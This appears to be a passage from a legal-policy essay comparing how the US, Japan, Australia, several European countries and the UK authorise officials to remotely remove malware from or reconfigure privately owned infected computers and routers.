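| Masquerade, April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Collected evidence, restored settings, closed the way in | Court authorisation | All the changes to settings |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | More than 100 servers, cleaned with foreign partners | Removed malware | Warrants | Nothing; the malware is gone |

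The ninth, in August 2023, was against Qakbot. According to TechYes' *Fbi doj qakbot botnet malware*, the FBI routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers and told infected computers to download a program that removed the malware. The Justice Department has also mentioned an operation against the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon.

Deletion is permanent, but an owner loses nothing if only malware disappears.

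### From deleting malware to closing the way in

The Exchange operation departed from earlier practice, even though the FBI did very little to each server. In *No Server Left Behind*, Iftimie (2021), a former national security official at the Justice Department, writes that in earlier operations the government had mostly acted on the attackers' command servers or interrupted their communications. The Exchange operation appeared to be the first time it had used criminal law to enter victims' computers on a wide scale. In the Coreflood case of 2011, victims had at least received instructions for opting out.

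The web shells had different names on different servers, which made them hard for owners to find. The FBI sent a command through each shell that made the server delete it. The Justice Department acknowledged that the FBI did not patch the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware. Iftimie, who supported the operation, regretted that unpatched servers remained exposed.

Later operations did more to stop attackers returning. In the KV operation, the FBI took steps against reinfection. In the Moobot case, Russian military intelligence officers had taken over malware that ordinary criminals had planted on routers with default passwords, and the FBI changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. According to the Justice Department, the FBI also recorded routing information for a time, in case the Russians tried to undo its work. Owners could remove the block by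 resetting the router, but if they then kept the default password, the router was open to attack again.

Operation Masquerade, the router operation of April 2026, went furthest in this direction. The hackers had changed the routers' settings so that some requests for websites went to fake copies. The Justice Department's account mentions no malware for the FBI to delete, so the repair consisted entirely of reconfiguring other people's routers.

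This progression has been uneven. PlugX had a self-delete command, so the FBI did not need to change anything else. The malware also spread through USB sticks, and blocking remote access would not have stopped that. Against Sality in 2026, the authorities and a security company redirected the botnet's traffic and seized domain names. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a private foundation working with internet providers to identify infections and help clean them up.

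The FBI has been more cautious about adding software. The committee that wrote the rule expected investigators to install software remotely on victims' computers, and the Qakbot uninstaller came close to that. But the FBI agent in the KV case added a footnote promising not to install anything. In the three router operations, the FBI changed settings and left the routers' own software in place.

Changing settings requires a broader reading of the law than deleting malware does. Iftimie compares deletion to seizing drugs in a raid, which works well enough because nobody has a legitimate claim to a hacker's web shell. But a firewall rule belongs to the owner and isn't criminal. The FBI agent in the KV case dealt with this by treating the whole router as an instrumentality of the crime. If that is right, it seems a judge could approve any change that would make the device less useful to criminals,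 including some that owners would hate.

### How precisely a warrant must describe its targets

During the drafting, critics objected that police would search many computers under one warrant, often without describing the computers or showing probable cause about their owners. Courts have held that a warrant naming several places needs probable cause for each. According to Edgar, the government answers that its warrants specify the code it will delete and the devices it will enter, even if nobody knows where those devices are or who owns them.

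How much a judge knows in advance has varied widely. In the Snake case, FBI agent Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* listed eight computers in five districts. Snake was malware that Russia's security service had used for espionage for almost twenty years. In the two months before the application, the FBI had confirmed that all eight computers were infected, using a tool it had built to imitate another Snake-infected machine.

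The judge in the PlugX case had no such list. The malware contacted a command server that French police had taken over, and the FBI learned which computers were infected only when they contacted it. The FBI would request each computer's IP address and, if the computer was in the United States, send a command that made the malware delete itself. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* reported that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over a year, so nobody could tell the judge how many computers the warrant would cover. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI repeatedly applied for another.

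The government's position has some merit. A test that only infected machines can pass identifies the thing to be seized more exactly than a street address does. Each computer's response also provides probable cause for that computer. The particularity requirement is meant to stop officers from rummaging, and a command that only the malware responds to cannot open the owner's private files.

But the test does not show what else a computer is used for, so the judge in the PlugX case could not know whether a given machine was in a bedroom or a clinic. That mattered little because the FBI sent every machine the same tested deletion command. It would matter much more if officials wanted to inspect a machine before deciding what to do. The Snake, KV and PlugX warrants all list the permitted steps in advance. The closest any of them comes to allowing discretion is a clause in the KV warrant that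 lets the FBI isolate leftover malware "as necessary".

The courts may never settle the dispute, because they can rule only if someone challenges a search. Defendants in the Playpen cases challenged the evidence against them, but foreign hackers almost never stand trial. A computer's owner could sue, but qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A court can dismiss a case on that ground without deciding whether the search was constitutional.

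### A criminal warrant for security work

Edgar quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who wrote after the Exchange operation that the government had "crossed a Rubicon". It had entered the computers of organisations that nobody suspected of wrongdoing, deleted files and told the owners only afterwards, if at all. The FBI has done more to each machine in most of its later operations.

Edgar mainly objects that these warrants have little to do with criminal investigation, because their purpose is to fix a security problem on devices that belong to victims. A magistrate judge asked to approve the KV operation had to decide whether there was probable cause. Nobody asked the judge to consider whether the operation would work or what might happen if it went wrong. The judge heard only from the government and had no independent technical adviser. Edgar thinks that is too little scrutiny for an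 operation on hundreds of routers across the country.

Edgar also worries that if the government may delete code because criminals use it, the same theory could justify deleting file-sharing programs, or data connected with cryptocurrency or abortion. If Congress ever banned strong encryption, officials might try to remove it from people's phones. The current rule would not allow these deletions in most cases, because it requires that somebody has damaged the computers or hidden their location. He accepts this but points out that the rule could expand. The 2016 amendment took effect without a vote in Congress, which supports his concern.

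Scott Shackelford, a law professor at Indiana University, said of Cyclops Blink that courts were becoming "de facto cybersecurity regulators" (CyberScoop, *DOJ’s Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go*). He feared that police in other countries would copy the FBI and go further. Canada's intelligence service has since cleaned infected routers, cameras and doorbells under a warrant power meant for reducing threats, according to The Hacker News' *Canada’s Spy Agency Used First-of-Its-Kind Warrant to Clean Botnet-Infected Devices* (2026). The amendment only lets judges issue warrants, and CyberScoop knew of no case in which the FBI had used it without one, so Shackelford went too far when he said that the FBI could now hack computers "at will" without a specific warrant.

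Shoba Pillay, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, was less troubled about privacy, because a court had approved the search. She was more concerned about the deletion, and asked whether the government could be confident that it was not affecting anything else on each system. The American Civil Liberties Union had similarly objected, before the amendment passed, that the damage from government malware is hard to predict and often irreversible.

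Other opponents expected forum shopping, meaning that prosecutors would take their applications to the friendliest judges. Prosecutors in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania have led or helped lead the Moobot, PlugX and Masquerade operations. They may have found a sympathetic court, or the FBI's Philadelphia office may have become good at such operations.

### The Justice Department's case

The Justice Department has always described the amendment as modest. In *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* (2016), Caldwell, then head of its criminal division, wrote that the change would not authorise any search the law did not already permit. She added that most courts already allowed one warrant to cover several computers. The amendment ensured that at least one judge could consider a warrant application, and without it investigators might need up to 94 warrants at once to free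 computers from a botnet.

She was right about the text, but the change had a larger practical effect than the text suggests. An operation that needs 94 simultaneous warrants will probably not happen, even if it is lawful in theory. Once a single judge could approve such operations, the FBI began carrying them out fairly regularly.

Two officials defended the operations in The Record's *FBI, DOJ defend ‘offensive’ actions against Chinese, Russian operations*. Adam Hickey of the Justice Department called them "operations of last resort". Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, said that public advisories and direct warnings had cut the Exchange and Cyclops Blink infections to about 7 to 9 percent of their original number before the FBI stepped in. He did not say how many owners would have fixed the problem without a warning, but the FBI had tried other measures first.

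Hickey also argued that the government has to act everywhere at once, because hackers would notice if agents approached owners one at a time and would change their methods. Forry gave the same reason for remote entry in the Snake case. That case involved only eight computers, so the FBI could have asked each owner, and several other victims had agreed to scans earlier in the investigation. Forry replied that the FBI had too few Snake specialists to visit every site at once, and that piecemeal action could alert the Russians, who might then do more damage or strengthen the malware. That is a good reason for secrecy before an operation, but it doesn't show that owners had ignored requests.

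Hickey compared the operations to going onto an innocent person's land to rescue a kidnap victim. In Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help*, April Falcon Doss likened the Exchange malware to armed bombs planted on private property in several states, which the FBI would defuse without waiting for each owner's permission. The bomb comparison suits the Exchange servers, which criminals could have used for ransomware at any moment. It suits PlugX less well, because the FBI spent more than four months sending deletion commands and had known about the malware family since at least 2012.

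The FBI had an outside expert check its method before the Exchange operation, Doss writes, and the Justice Department credits MIT Lincoln Laboratory with helping to test the Masquerade commands. But the FBI arranged these checks voluntarily, and Doss, who supported the Exchange operation, notes that no law required such a review. She proposes that the government publish a list of factors to weigh before applying for a warrant, including how precisely it can identify the malware, whether removing it could harm anything else and how much outside testing it has done.

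The record so far also favours the government. Edgar found no apparent harm from the operations he discussed, and he praised the FBI for the results. However, an owner whose router failed the week of an operation might not have connected the failure with the FBI. The operations also used short, tested commands, so their record supports only operations of that kind.

### Edgar's proposed statute

Edgar wants Congress to replace these warrants with a law written for the purpose, though he gives a short outline rather than a complete bill. The law would allow remote deletion only if voluntary approaches have failed, hackers have taken control of innocent owners' devices, the operation does not interfere with the devices' legitimate functions, and the government does not seek or copy anything else on them.

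He adds four safeguards:

- Courts could seek independent technical advice about what might go wrong, and Congress might require them to.
- They could impose rules for handling any private data that officials obtain, even by accident.
- The government would have to audit each operation and report to the court on whether it had worked and what mistakes it had made.
- Congress would deal separately with software that unmasks suspects, as in Playpen, and allow it only after further study, if at all.

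These conditions would rule out more operations than they seem to. Snake and PlugX would probably pass, since the FBI disabled or deleted the malware and took almost nothing else. Moobot would probably fail, because the FBI copied stolen data and recorded routing information, and its block on remote management removed a function that some owners may have used. Masquerade would also be doubtful, because the FBI collected evidence and restored settings, while Edgar writes only about deleting malicious code. However, a thorough repair includes blocking the route the attackers used to get in.

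Congress could deal with this by allowing officials to change a setting when the attacker used it to get in, the owner can easily change it back, and an independent expert has tested the change. It would also have to decide about evidence. Officials who only want to repair a router need very little data from it, and if they want more for an investigation, they can apply for an ordinary warrant.

The government could instead use civil injunctions, which are court orders to prevent future harm. Prosecutors already use them against some kinds of fraud, and in 2014 they obtained one to cut the Gameover Zeus botnet off from its domain names. A bill introduced in the Congress of 2021–22 would have extended this power to hacking that damages at least 100 computers in a year. An injunction suits this purpose better than a search warrant because the judge considers what is needed to prevent continuing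 injury. But as the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill was meant to give prosecutors more power to shut down botnets, so Congress would still have to add Edgar's technical review and his limits on what officials may do to a victim's device.

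## Finding the legal basis: Japanese and Australian statutes

Since 1 October 2026, Japanese police and soldiers have been able to enter a server used for attacks and make it unable to continue them, without asking a court. The law calls this neutralisation. They act under a standing power, meaning a statutory power to enter or change computers that does not depend on a criminal search warrant. Australia has kept the warrant but given it a new purpose, and it has a separate emergency power for critical infrastructure.

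### What Japan changed

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed two acts in May 2025. The main act makes operators of critical infrastructure report attacks and will let the government analyse communications data. The second provides the power to enter servers by amending older laws, as the software engineer Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*. It changed the Police Duties Execution Act, which sets out what officers may do in emergencies, and the Self-Defense Forces Act, which governs the military. The law against unauthorised access did not change, so a company that hacked back at its attacker could still be committing a crime.

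Jxck attributes the demand for the power partly to the FBI's operation against the KV botnet and partly to attacks in Japan, including the 2023 ransomware attack on the port of Nagoya.

The police act lets an officer intervene on finding communications or files connected with a cyberattack and an urgent need to act, because serious harm to life, body or property is likely if nobody does. The officer may order whoever runs the computer to take the steps normally necessary to prevent the harm, or may take those steps remotely without trying an order first.

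An infected router in an Osaka flat could meet this test if it were part of a dangerous enough attack. A router with a guessable password and no malware could not, because there would be no attack traffic or files to find. (NOTICE tests such devices under its own statute.)

"Normally necessary" is much looser than the wording of the FBI's warrants, which list each permitted step. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, a 2025 overview on Nippon.com, describes measures officials could take, such as tracking stolen files that carry a hidden marker, disabling relay servers, or flooding an attacker's server with requests until it stops working. A relay server is often a third-party computer that the attacker has hijacked. The security company Recorded Future warns in *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) that the authorities may act against malicious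 systems on hosting providers' infrastructure.

### Police first, then soldiers

Only specially trained officers may use the police power, and the police normally take the lead even when the server is abroad. The military joins the police when an attack is unusually sophisticated and organised, typically with a foreign government behind it.

Japan's military can be deployed only if the prime minister orders what the amended Self-Defense Forces Act calls communications protection measures. The attack must come from abroad and threaten important computers, such as those of the government or critical infrastructure, but there need not be a war or a breakdown of public order. The military must also have skills or information essential to the response, and the commission that supervises the police must request the deployment or agree to it.

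### The commission and the urgency exception

An independent body called the Cyber Communications Oversight Commission, rather than a judge, approves each neutralisation. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The government set up the commission in April 2026, and according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), it will also assess whether officials acted appropriately.

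If there is no time to ask, officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards. Jxck thinks this leaves them a lot of discretion. The law makes the problem worse because the police act allows neutralisation only when it is urgent, and urgency is also the reason for skipping approval. The exception could become the normal route unless the commission insists on the difference between "serious harm is likely soon" and "there is no time even for a phone call". If the commission could answer within an hour at any time of night, officials would have little excuse for using the exception.

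A specialist commission has one advantage over an American magistrate judge: it will see every application, so its members can learn which methods work and which promises the police tend to break. But the owner has no say in either system, and members who hear only from the police for years may start to think as they do.

### Entering a house to save a life

The police power is based on a doctrine called immediate enforcement. Ordinarily the state must first order someone to do something and can use force only if they refuse. When danger is imminent, officers may skip the order. Jxck's examples are disarming someone who is waving a knife and entering a house without permission because someone inside is screaming.

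The doctrine suits remote repair better than American search warrants do in one respect. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so a Japanese officer does not have to describe blocking a port as "seizing" a router. It also works well in the clearest cases. Stopping a server whose commands are locking a hospital's files, for example, resembles taking away a knife.

The comparison with the house is weaker because an officer outside the door hears the scream, while an officer looking at network traffic has to infer the danger, often from signs that an attacker could fake. Officers also usually break down a door to help somebody inside, whereas they enter a hijacked server mostly to protect strangers, and the server's owner bears the risk that something will break.

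Firefighting is a better comparison. Japan's fire law lets crews break up a building to stop a fire from spreading, and it provides compensation when the building was not itself in danger. The owner is compensated for a sacrifice made for other people, which the house analogy obscures.

The bigger difficulty is timing, because the new system lets police and soldiers enter servers before any damage occurs, as テレ朝NEWS reported in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). Senior government figures described it to the broadcaster as going on the offensive, and as something close to the ability to strike enemy bases. But such a strike takes planning, and if officials have spent three weeks mapping an attacker's servers, they have had time to seek a judge's approval.

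Immediate enforcement therefore justifies less than the statute seems to allow. It supports the smallest step that will stop a current or imminent attack. It does little to justify a long clean-up afterwards, or an agent spending hours searching a server for other problems, because by then the emergency is over and someone can contact the owner.

### Objections in Japan

Article 35 of Japan's constitution requires a warrant for entries, searches and seizures. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that Article 35 can apply outside criminal procedure, although it upheld the tax inspection in question. The usual argument that neutralisation needs no warrant because it is not a criminal investigation is therefore incomplete. The government's stronger argument is that an emergency leaves no time to go to court. This works for real emergencies, but it is again hard to apply to operations that officials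 planned weeks ahead.

Critics have complained more about threats to the secrecy of communications, which Article 21 protects. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) makes the charge in its headline. The complaint is about the power to analyse communications data, which, according to Recorded Future, does not start until 23 November 2027.

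The main act contains a fairly detailed reply, which 日本時事新聞's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」 古川サイバー担当相* (2026) sets out article by article. The government may collect only communications that start or end abroad or pass through Japan between two foreign points. It can get them in two ways:

- An infrastructure operator can agree to hand over communications to which it is a party. The government must tell the commission about the agreement.
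- The government can have traffic copied from equipment that connects Japan with other countries. This needs the commission's approval in advance.

Without anyone looking at the data, software must then select what matches at least two conditions, such as an IP address linked to an attack, and delete the rest at once. Email addresses and other identifying details must be replaced with codes.

These selection rules deal with traffic. They don't cover the stored email or customer records that an officer may come across after entering a server. What officers may look at once they are inside probably matters more for privacy.

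The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote in *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* that the legislation raised serious questions about oversight and civil liberties. The Diet's role in appointments is some protection against a commission that simply does what the prime minister wants. The members' independence in practice will depend on how often they refuse, and they have had this job for only two months.

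### GMO asks the state to strike

The first public test came within weeks, when attackers broke into Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, which rents Windows servers to people who run automated currency trading. The service's owner, GMO Internet Group, said up to 26,739 servers might have been affected (Stan, 2026, *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*). From 21 October, customers reported trades they had not made. The attackers threatened to keep trading through accounts at more than 70 brokers, publish customers' data and launch a ransomware attack.

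The attackers demanded about ¥8 billion (roughly $51 million), according to GMOインターネットグループ's *【重要】「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」への不正アクセスに関する現在の対応について（第8報）* (2026). GMO refused to pay, and on 24 October it asked the government to trace, block and neutralise the attackers' infrastructure, which it said would be the first use of the new powers.

Many people online thought GMO was shifting the blame. GMO's head, Masatoshi Kumagai, had admitted that the company's security experts had pointed out problems beforehand and that staff had not fixed them fast enough. 岡田 (2026) reports in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請 「責任転嫁では」SNSで批判も* that critics also raised two legal points, that GMO is not one of the infrastructure operators the government has designated and that the state, not companies, decides when to use the power.

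Kumagai replied that he understood both points but asked the government to consider the effect on people's savings rather than the formal categories. He has a fair case, at least regarding the police. Designation brings a duty to report attacks, but the test in the police act is only serious harm to life, body or property, which draining thousands of trading accounts would surely meet. Jxck agrees that designation is irrelevant but says the request made no sense, because a burglary victim reports the crime and does not ask the police to search a particular house.

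GMO could enter its own servers without the state's help, and it had already shut the service down. It also worried about malware on customers' home computers, so it asked for volunteers and sent staff around the country to collect machines for analysis. Before the attackers' deadline of noon on 27 October, it told customers to back up their files, disconnect from the network and unplug their computers. This was clumsy, but the owners consented to all of it. The new power was necessary only for the attackers' own servers and any machines they had hijacked along the way, and nothing public shows that the police knew where those were.

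Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers on 26 October that the government would choose among all its options, including neutralisation, once it had established the facts of an attack (首相官邸, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議*, 2026). By early December there was no public report that Japan had neutralised anything, for GMO or anyone else. That is weak evidence of restraint, because Japan does not plan to announce individual operations.

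### November's push to watch domestic traffic

Attackers hit dozens of companies and agencies that autumn, including GMO, and on 6 November the government announced an emergency package, as SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports. Takaichi told Toshiharu Furukawa, the cybersecurity minister, to consider amending the main act to improve intelligence gathering. According to the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸), she also wanted infrastructure operators' reports to arrive within hours, or at least on the same day, and asked for a way to monitor suspicious traffic to private companies.

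Her Liberal Democratic Party had gone further in October, urging the government to consider using purely domestic communications if foreign ones proved insufficient. Furukawa was cautious when a reporter asked about this on 10 November. He said discussion was only beginning, that getting more companies to share information might also help, and that nobody yet knew what problems the existing monitoring rules would cause, because they were not in force. 日本時事新聞 found the last reason unconvincing and called on the government to publish draft safeguards and a timetable.

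The law leaves a gap when a command server in Tokyo controls hijacked routers in Osaka. The traffic between them never crosses the border, so the government may not keep it for analysis. Seeing that traffic would give police much better evidence about which machines to enter. It would also lead them to many more machines that belong to innocent households, so widening monitoring partly means deciding to enter more household devices.

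AI has added to the pressure. Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said in late October that the system might already be obsolete, less than a month after it started. 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) reports that he argued attackers use AI without the restrictions that defenders face, and that he called for a "2.0" law. Kumagai also called the GMO attack a symbol of the AI era, though critics noted that he offered no evidence that the attackers had used AI.

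Recorded Future expects, with moderate confidence, that the main constraint on the Japanese system will be connecting clues from different victims quickly enough. A faster power of entry would not help much if officials did not know where to use it.

### Australia's disruption warrants

The FBI has to present the repair of a private computer as a search. Australia dealt with that problem in the Surveillance Legislation Amendment (Identify and Disrupt) Act 2021, which created the data disruption warrant. The warrant lets the federal police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission add, copy, delete or alter data on a computer to frustrate a crime rather than to collect evidence.

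An officer applying for an Australian data disruption warrant must reasonably suspect that someone is committing or likely to commit an offence, generally one with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. The officer must also reasonably suspect that disrupting the data would substantially help to prevent the offence. A judge or a member of an administrative tribunal decides whether the disruption is reasonably necessary and proportionate. They must consider whether the offence could be frustrated another way and how the operation would affect people who use the computer lawfully. A warrant can last up to 90 days.

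The target can be a computer that a suspect is likely to use, even if nobody knows who the suspect is, so a dentist's hijacked server could qualify. The Act gives the computer's owner some protection. Officers may not interfere with other people's lawful use of a computer unless the warrant's purpose requires it, and they may not permanently deprive anyone of money or property other than data. The exception for data is large, since a small business may have only data on its server.

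A senior officer can approve the disruption instead if there is an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial damage to property. The agency then has 48 hours to ask a judge or tribunal member to approve the officer's authorisation.

Dennis Richardson, a former head of Australia's domestic intelligence service, recommended in his *Comprehensive Review of the Legal Framework of the National Intelligence Community*, published in 2020, that law enforcement agencies be given no disruption powers. The government rejected that advice. In 2021 the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security supported the bill but wanted only judges of the higher courts to issue these warrants. Parliament still let tribunal members issue them. The committee was right, because tribunal members serve fixed terms and may hope for reappointment, which makes it harder for them to refuse the police.

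Australia's disruption powers were to lapse in September 2026, five years after they began, unless Parliament extended them. Anyone citing them as current law should first check whether it did, though they are useful as a model for drafting either way.

### Australia's power of last resort

A second Australian power, unrelated to crime, comes from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended in 2021. It lets the home affairs minister authorise the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to intervene in the systems of a power company, hospital or other critical operator. The agency may then install programs, change data or disconnect machines.

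The government may use the power only if a cyber incident threatens serious damage to Australia's stability, defence or security, and no other law can offer an effective response. The owner must also be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and ordering the owner to act must be impractical. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree, and an authorisation lasts no more than 20 days. The power seems to have gone unused in its first years.

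Before the intervention power became law, technology companies, including Microsoft, argued that outsiders who do not know a network could make an incident worse. That is a serious objection to using any outsider, human or AI, but the conditions partly answer it, because the agency can intervene only where the people who know the network have failed or refused.

### Who approves, how fast and on what evidence

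| Power | Who approves | Can officials act first? | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, police | The oversight commission | Yes, if there is no time to ask; they notify it afterwards | Signs of an attack, and likely serious harm if nobody acts |
| Japan, military | The prime minister orders deployment; the commission approves measures | Only after the prime minister's order, then as for the police | A highly organised attack from abroad on important computers, and a need for military skills |
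| Australia, disruption warrant | A judge or tribunal member | Yes, with a senior officer's approval; the agency must apply within 48 hours | Reasonable suspicion of an offence; disruption is necessary and proportionate |
| Australia, infrastructure intervention | The home affairs minister, with two colleagues' agreement | No | A grave incident, an owner who cannot or will not act, and no other effective remedy |

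Japan's police power is the quickest of the four and would be the most useful against a fast worm. It is also the only one that lets officials into a private computer without a minister's order and without having to consider alternatives. Australia's intervention power comes closest to a proper necessity test, but it depends entirely on politicians, who may be under pressure to be seen to act.

A legislator could combine the better parts of the Japanese and Australian statutes. Any statute on third-party computers should include the Australian test of whether the owner can or will act, with an exception for cases where asking would take too long. A standing commission like Japan's could apply the test at any hour, and the 48-hour limit would prevent long delays in any steps left until afterwards.

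Neither country requires officials to prove that their method works. The Australian minister must at least be satisfied that an intervention is technically feasible. But an applicant under any of these laws could get approval without showing that anyone had tried the planned steps on a machine like the target.

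## Finding the legal basis: European and British law

European police have removed malware from hundreds of thousands of private computers, in some cases without a statute that mentions such removal. The laws that let them hack were mostly written for searching a suspect's device. In November 2026 Germany's parliament passed a law meant to stop attacks, but much of it still resembles a surveillance law.

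### Retadup and the gendarmes' server

According to ENISA (2020), the EU's cybersecurity agency, Retadup was a worm that infected Windows computers in Latin America and used them to mine cryptocurrency. It sometimes also delivered ransomware or a password stealer. The antivirus company Avast began watching it closely in March 2019 and, as SecurityWeek reported, found a flaw in how infected machines communicated with their command server. The flaw let anyone with access to that server make the malware remove itself.

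Most of the servers were in France, so Avast went to the cybercrime centre of the gendarmerie, one of the country's two national police forces. The gendarmes obtained a copy of the command server from the company hosting it. They gave Avast a version without victims' private information, which was still enough to count the infections.

In July a prosecutor approved the clean-up and the gendarmes replaced the criminals' server with their own, according to SystemTek's *Avast and French Police Remove Retadup Malware From 850,000 PCs* (2019). Several thousand infected computers contacted the new server in the first second. By the time Avast published its account, the malware had deleted itself from more than 850,000 machines. Security Affairs' *French Police remotely disinfected 850,000 PCs from RETADUP bot* adds that the gendarmes planned to keep the server running for a few more months to reach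 the remaining infected computers.

As in the FBI's PlugX operation, the infected computers initiated contact, and uninfected ones were never involved. This is one of the least risky ways to change someone else's computer.

The legal basis is less clear. The closest rule in French criminal procedure is in the part about searches. Once investigators have copied data that is illegal or dangerous to possess or use, a prosecutor can order them to delete the original from a device they have not seized. Malware fits that description quite well, but the rule assumes that officers are searching a particular place, and in this case 850,000 computers, most of them abroad, were contacting a server.

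The European Court of Human Rights held in *Moulin v. France* (2010), a case about detention, that French prosecutors are not independent enough of the government to count as a judicial authority. This hardly matters for a self-delete command, but it would for anything riskier, because nobody outside the prosecution service would have checked the plan.

### PlugX and the disinfection portal

The PlugX clean-up of 2024 began when researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address that old copies of the malware still contacted. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries connected to it over six months, although only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day.

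Sekoia found two ways to clean these machines. One removed PlugX from the computer alone, and the other also cleaned USB drives. The second is more thorough but accesses drives that hold the owner's files. The Record reported that Sekoia worried about the legality of a mass clean-up. The company left the decision to national authorities and offered them what it called a "sovereign disinfection process", according to Security Affairs.

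In practice, officials from a participating country logged in to a website, looked at statistics about infected machines and selected the networks they wanted to clean. When a machine at a matching address contacted the server, the server sent it a small removal program or command and recorded that it had done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports 59,475 of these, sent to 5,539 addresses. That is almost eleven per address, perhaps because several computers shared a connection or because people kept plugging in the same infected USB stick.

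The Paris prosecutor's office opened a preliminary investigation, and the gendarmerie began the clean-up on 18 July 2024. The prosecutor put the number of French victims at about 3,000. The FBI needed warrants from a judge to clean American machines.

The portal sensibly let each government apply its own law, but it also made cleaning up a whole network very easy. An official could select a range of addresses without knowing whether it belonged to a university or a hospital. The safety of the operation depended almost entirely on Sekoia's removal method, so using the same portal with an agent that chose its own repairs would be reckless.

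### Emotet and the missing statute

The Emotet malware infected computers and then let in other criminals' malware. The US Department of Justice put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. That January, police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded the file during a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

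The file also contained an instruction to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's clock. SearchSecurity confirmed with Europol that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, led this part (*Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*). Roughly a million systems were still infected. The uninstaller stopped Emotet's services and deleted the setting that started it, but left behind other files and any malware that Emotet had let in, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021).

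The BKA went further than the gendarmes had against Retadup. The gendarmes made existing malware destroy itself, whereas the BKA put its own program on victims' computers and left it there for up to three months.

German lawyers asked what statute allowed that. The BKA had said in January that infected systems would communicate only with a server set up to secure evidence, which sounds like criminal procedure. But an uninstaller doesn't secure evidence and, if anything, destroys some. Its purpose was to avert danger, which in Germany is mainly the job of the sixteen states' police. The BKA could act to avert danger only in a few fields, such as terrorism.

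Later events support the critics. When the interior ministry proposed new powers in 2026, the detectives' association BDK welcomed the draft because it would, for the first time, expressly allow federal agencies to stop cyberattacks preventively (BDK, 2026). Governments sometimes legislate only to remove doubt, so the draft doesn't prove that the Emotet operation was unlawful. No court seems to have ruled on the operation, perhaps because owners have little reason to sue if it removed only Emotet from their computers.

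An emergency could justify the January step much better than the April one, because once the file had cut the criminals off, the BKA had three months to warn owners through their providers or ask a court or parliament for authority.

### The Dutch hacking power

The Netherlands faced this problem earlier, in 2010, when Dutch police took over the servers of the Bredolab botnet and used the botnet to display a warning on infected computers. Lawyers doubted that the police had the right to do this, since Dutch law then gave them no power to hack. The Computer Crime Act III, in force since March 2019, gives them that power.

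A prosecutor may order officers to enter a computer that a suspect is using if the investigation urgently requires it and an investigating judge has first authorised the order in writing. The offence must seriously disrupt the legal order and be one for which the law allows pre-trial detention, which usually means a maximum sentence of at least four years. Officers may copy stored files or make data inaccessible only if the offence has a maximum sentence of at least eight years or is on a government list, which includes several computer crimes with shorter maximum sentences. An order lasts four weeks, and the prosecutor can apply to renew it.

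Making data inaccessible is close to repair, and officers can do it to end an offence or prevent new ones. They could therefore disable a botnet's command files. It is less clear that they could clean up every infected laptop, because they would have to argue that a criminal who controls a family's laptop is "using" it. That argument is plausible if the laptop is currently sending spam, but strained if the malware is dormant.

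The act and its decree also regulate the hacking software. An inspection service within the police must normally approve a tool before officers use it, and a technical team separate from the detectives on the case does the hacking and logs it. Afterwards the team must remove the tool. If it can't, and what remains could affect how the computer works, the prosecutor must tell whoever manages the computer how to get rid of it. (Dutch inspectors have since criticised how the police apply the approval rule.)

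No other hacking law described so far requires anyone to approve the tool. But the inspection is mainly about evidence. It covers whether the tool records accurately and whether anyone could tamper with the results, so a tool could pass and still crash an old router.

### British equipment interference

British law calls official hacking "equipment interference". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a targeted warrant to an intelligence agency to protect national security, to prevent or detect serious crime, or in some cases to protect economic well-being. A chief constable or an officer of similar rank issues police warrants, generally only for serious crime. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must also approve both kinds of warrant.

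The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and the act requires everyone involved to consider whether less intrusive means would do. In an urgent case officials can start before this review, but the commissioner must then decide within three working days. An ordinary warrant lasts six months.

Targeted warrants can be broader than their name suggests. A warrant can cover the equipment of one person, of a group with a common purpose, or of everyone relevant to a single investigation. It can also cover any equipment that someone may be using for a particular activity, so it could target a botnet of hijacked routers even though the routers' owners are innocent. Bulk warrants are broader still, but only the intelligence agencies can get them, and only when national security is at stake and the main purpose is to get information about people overseas.

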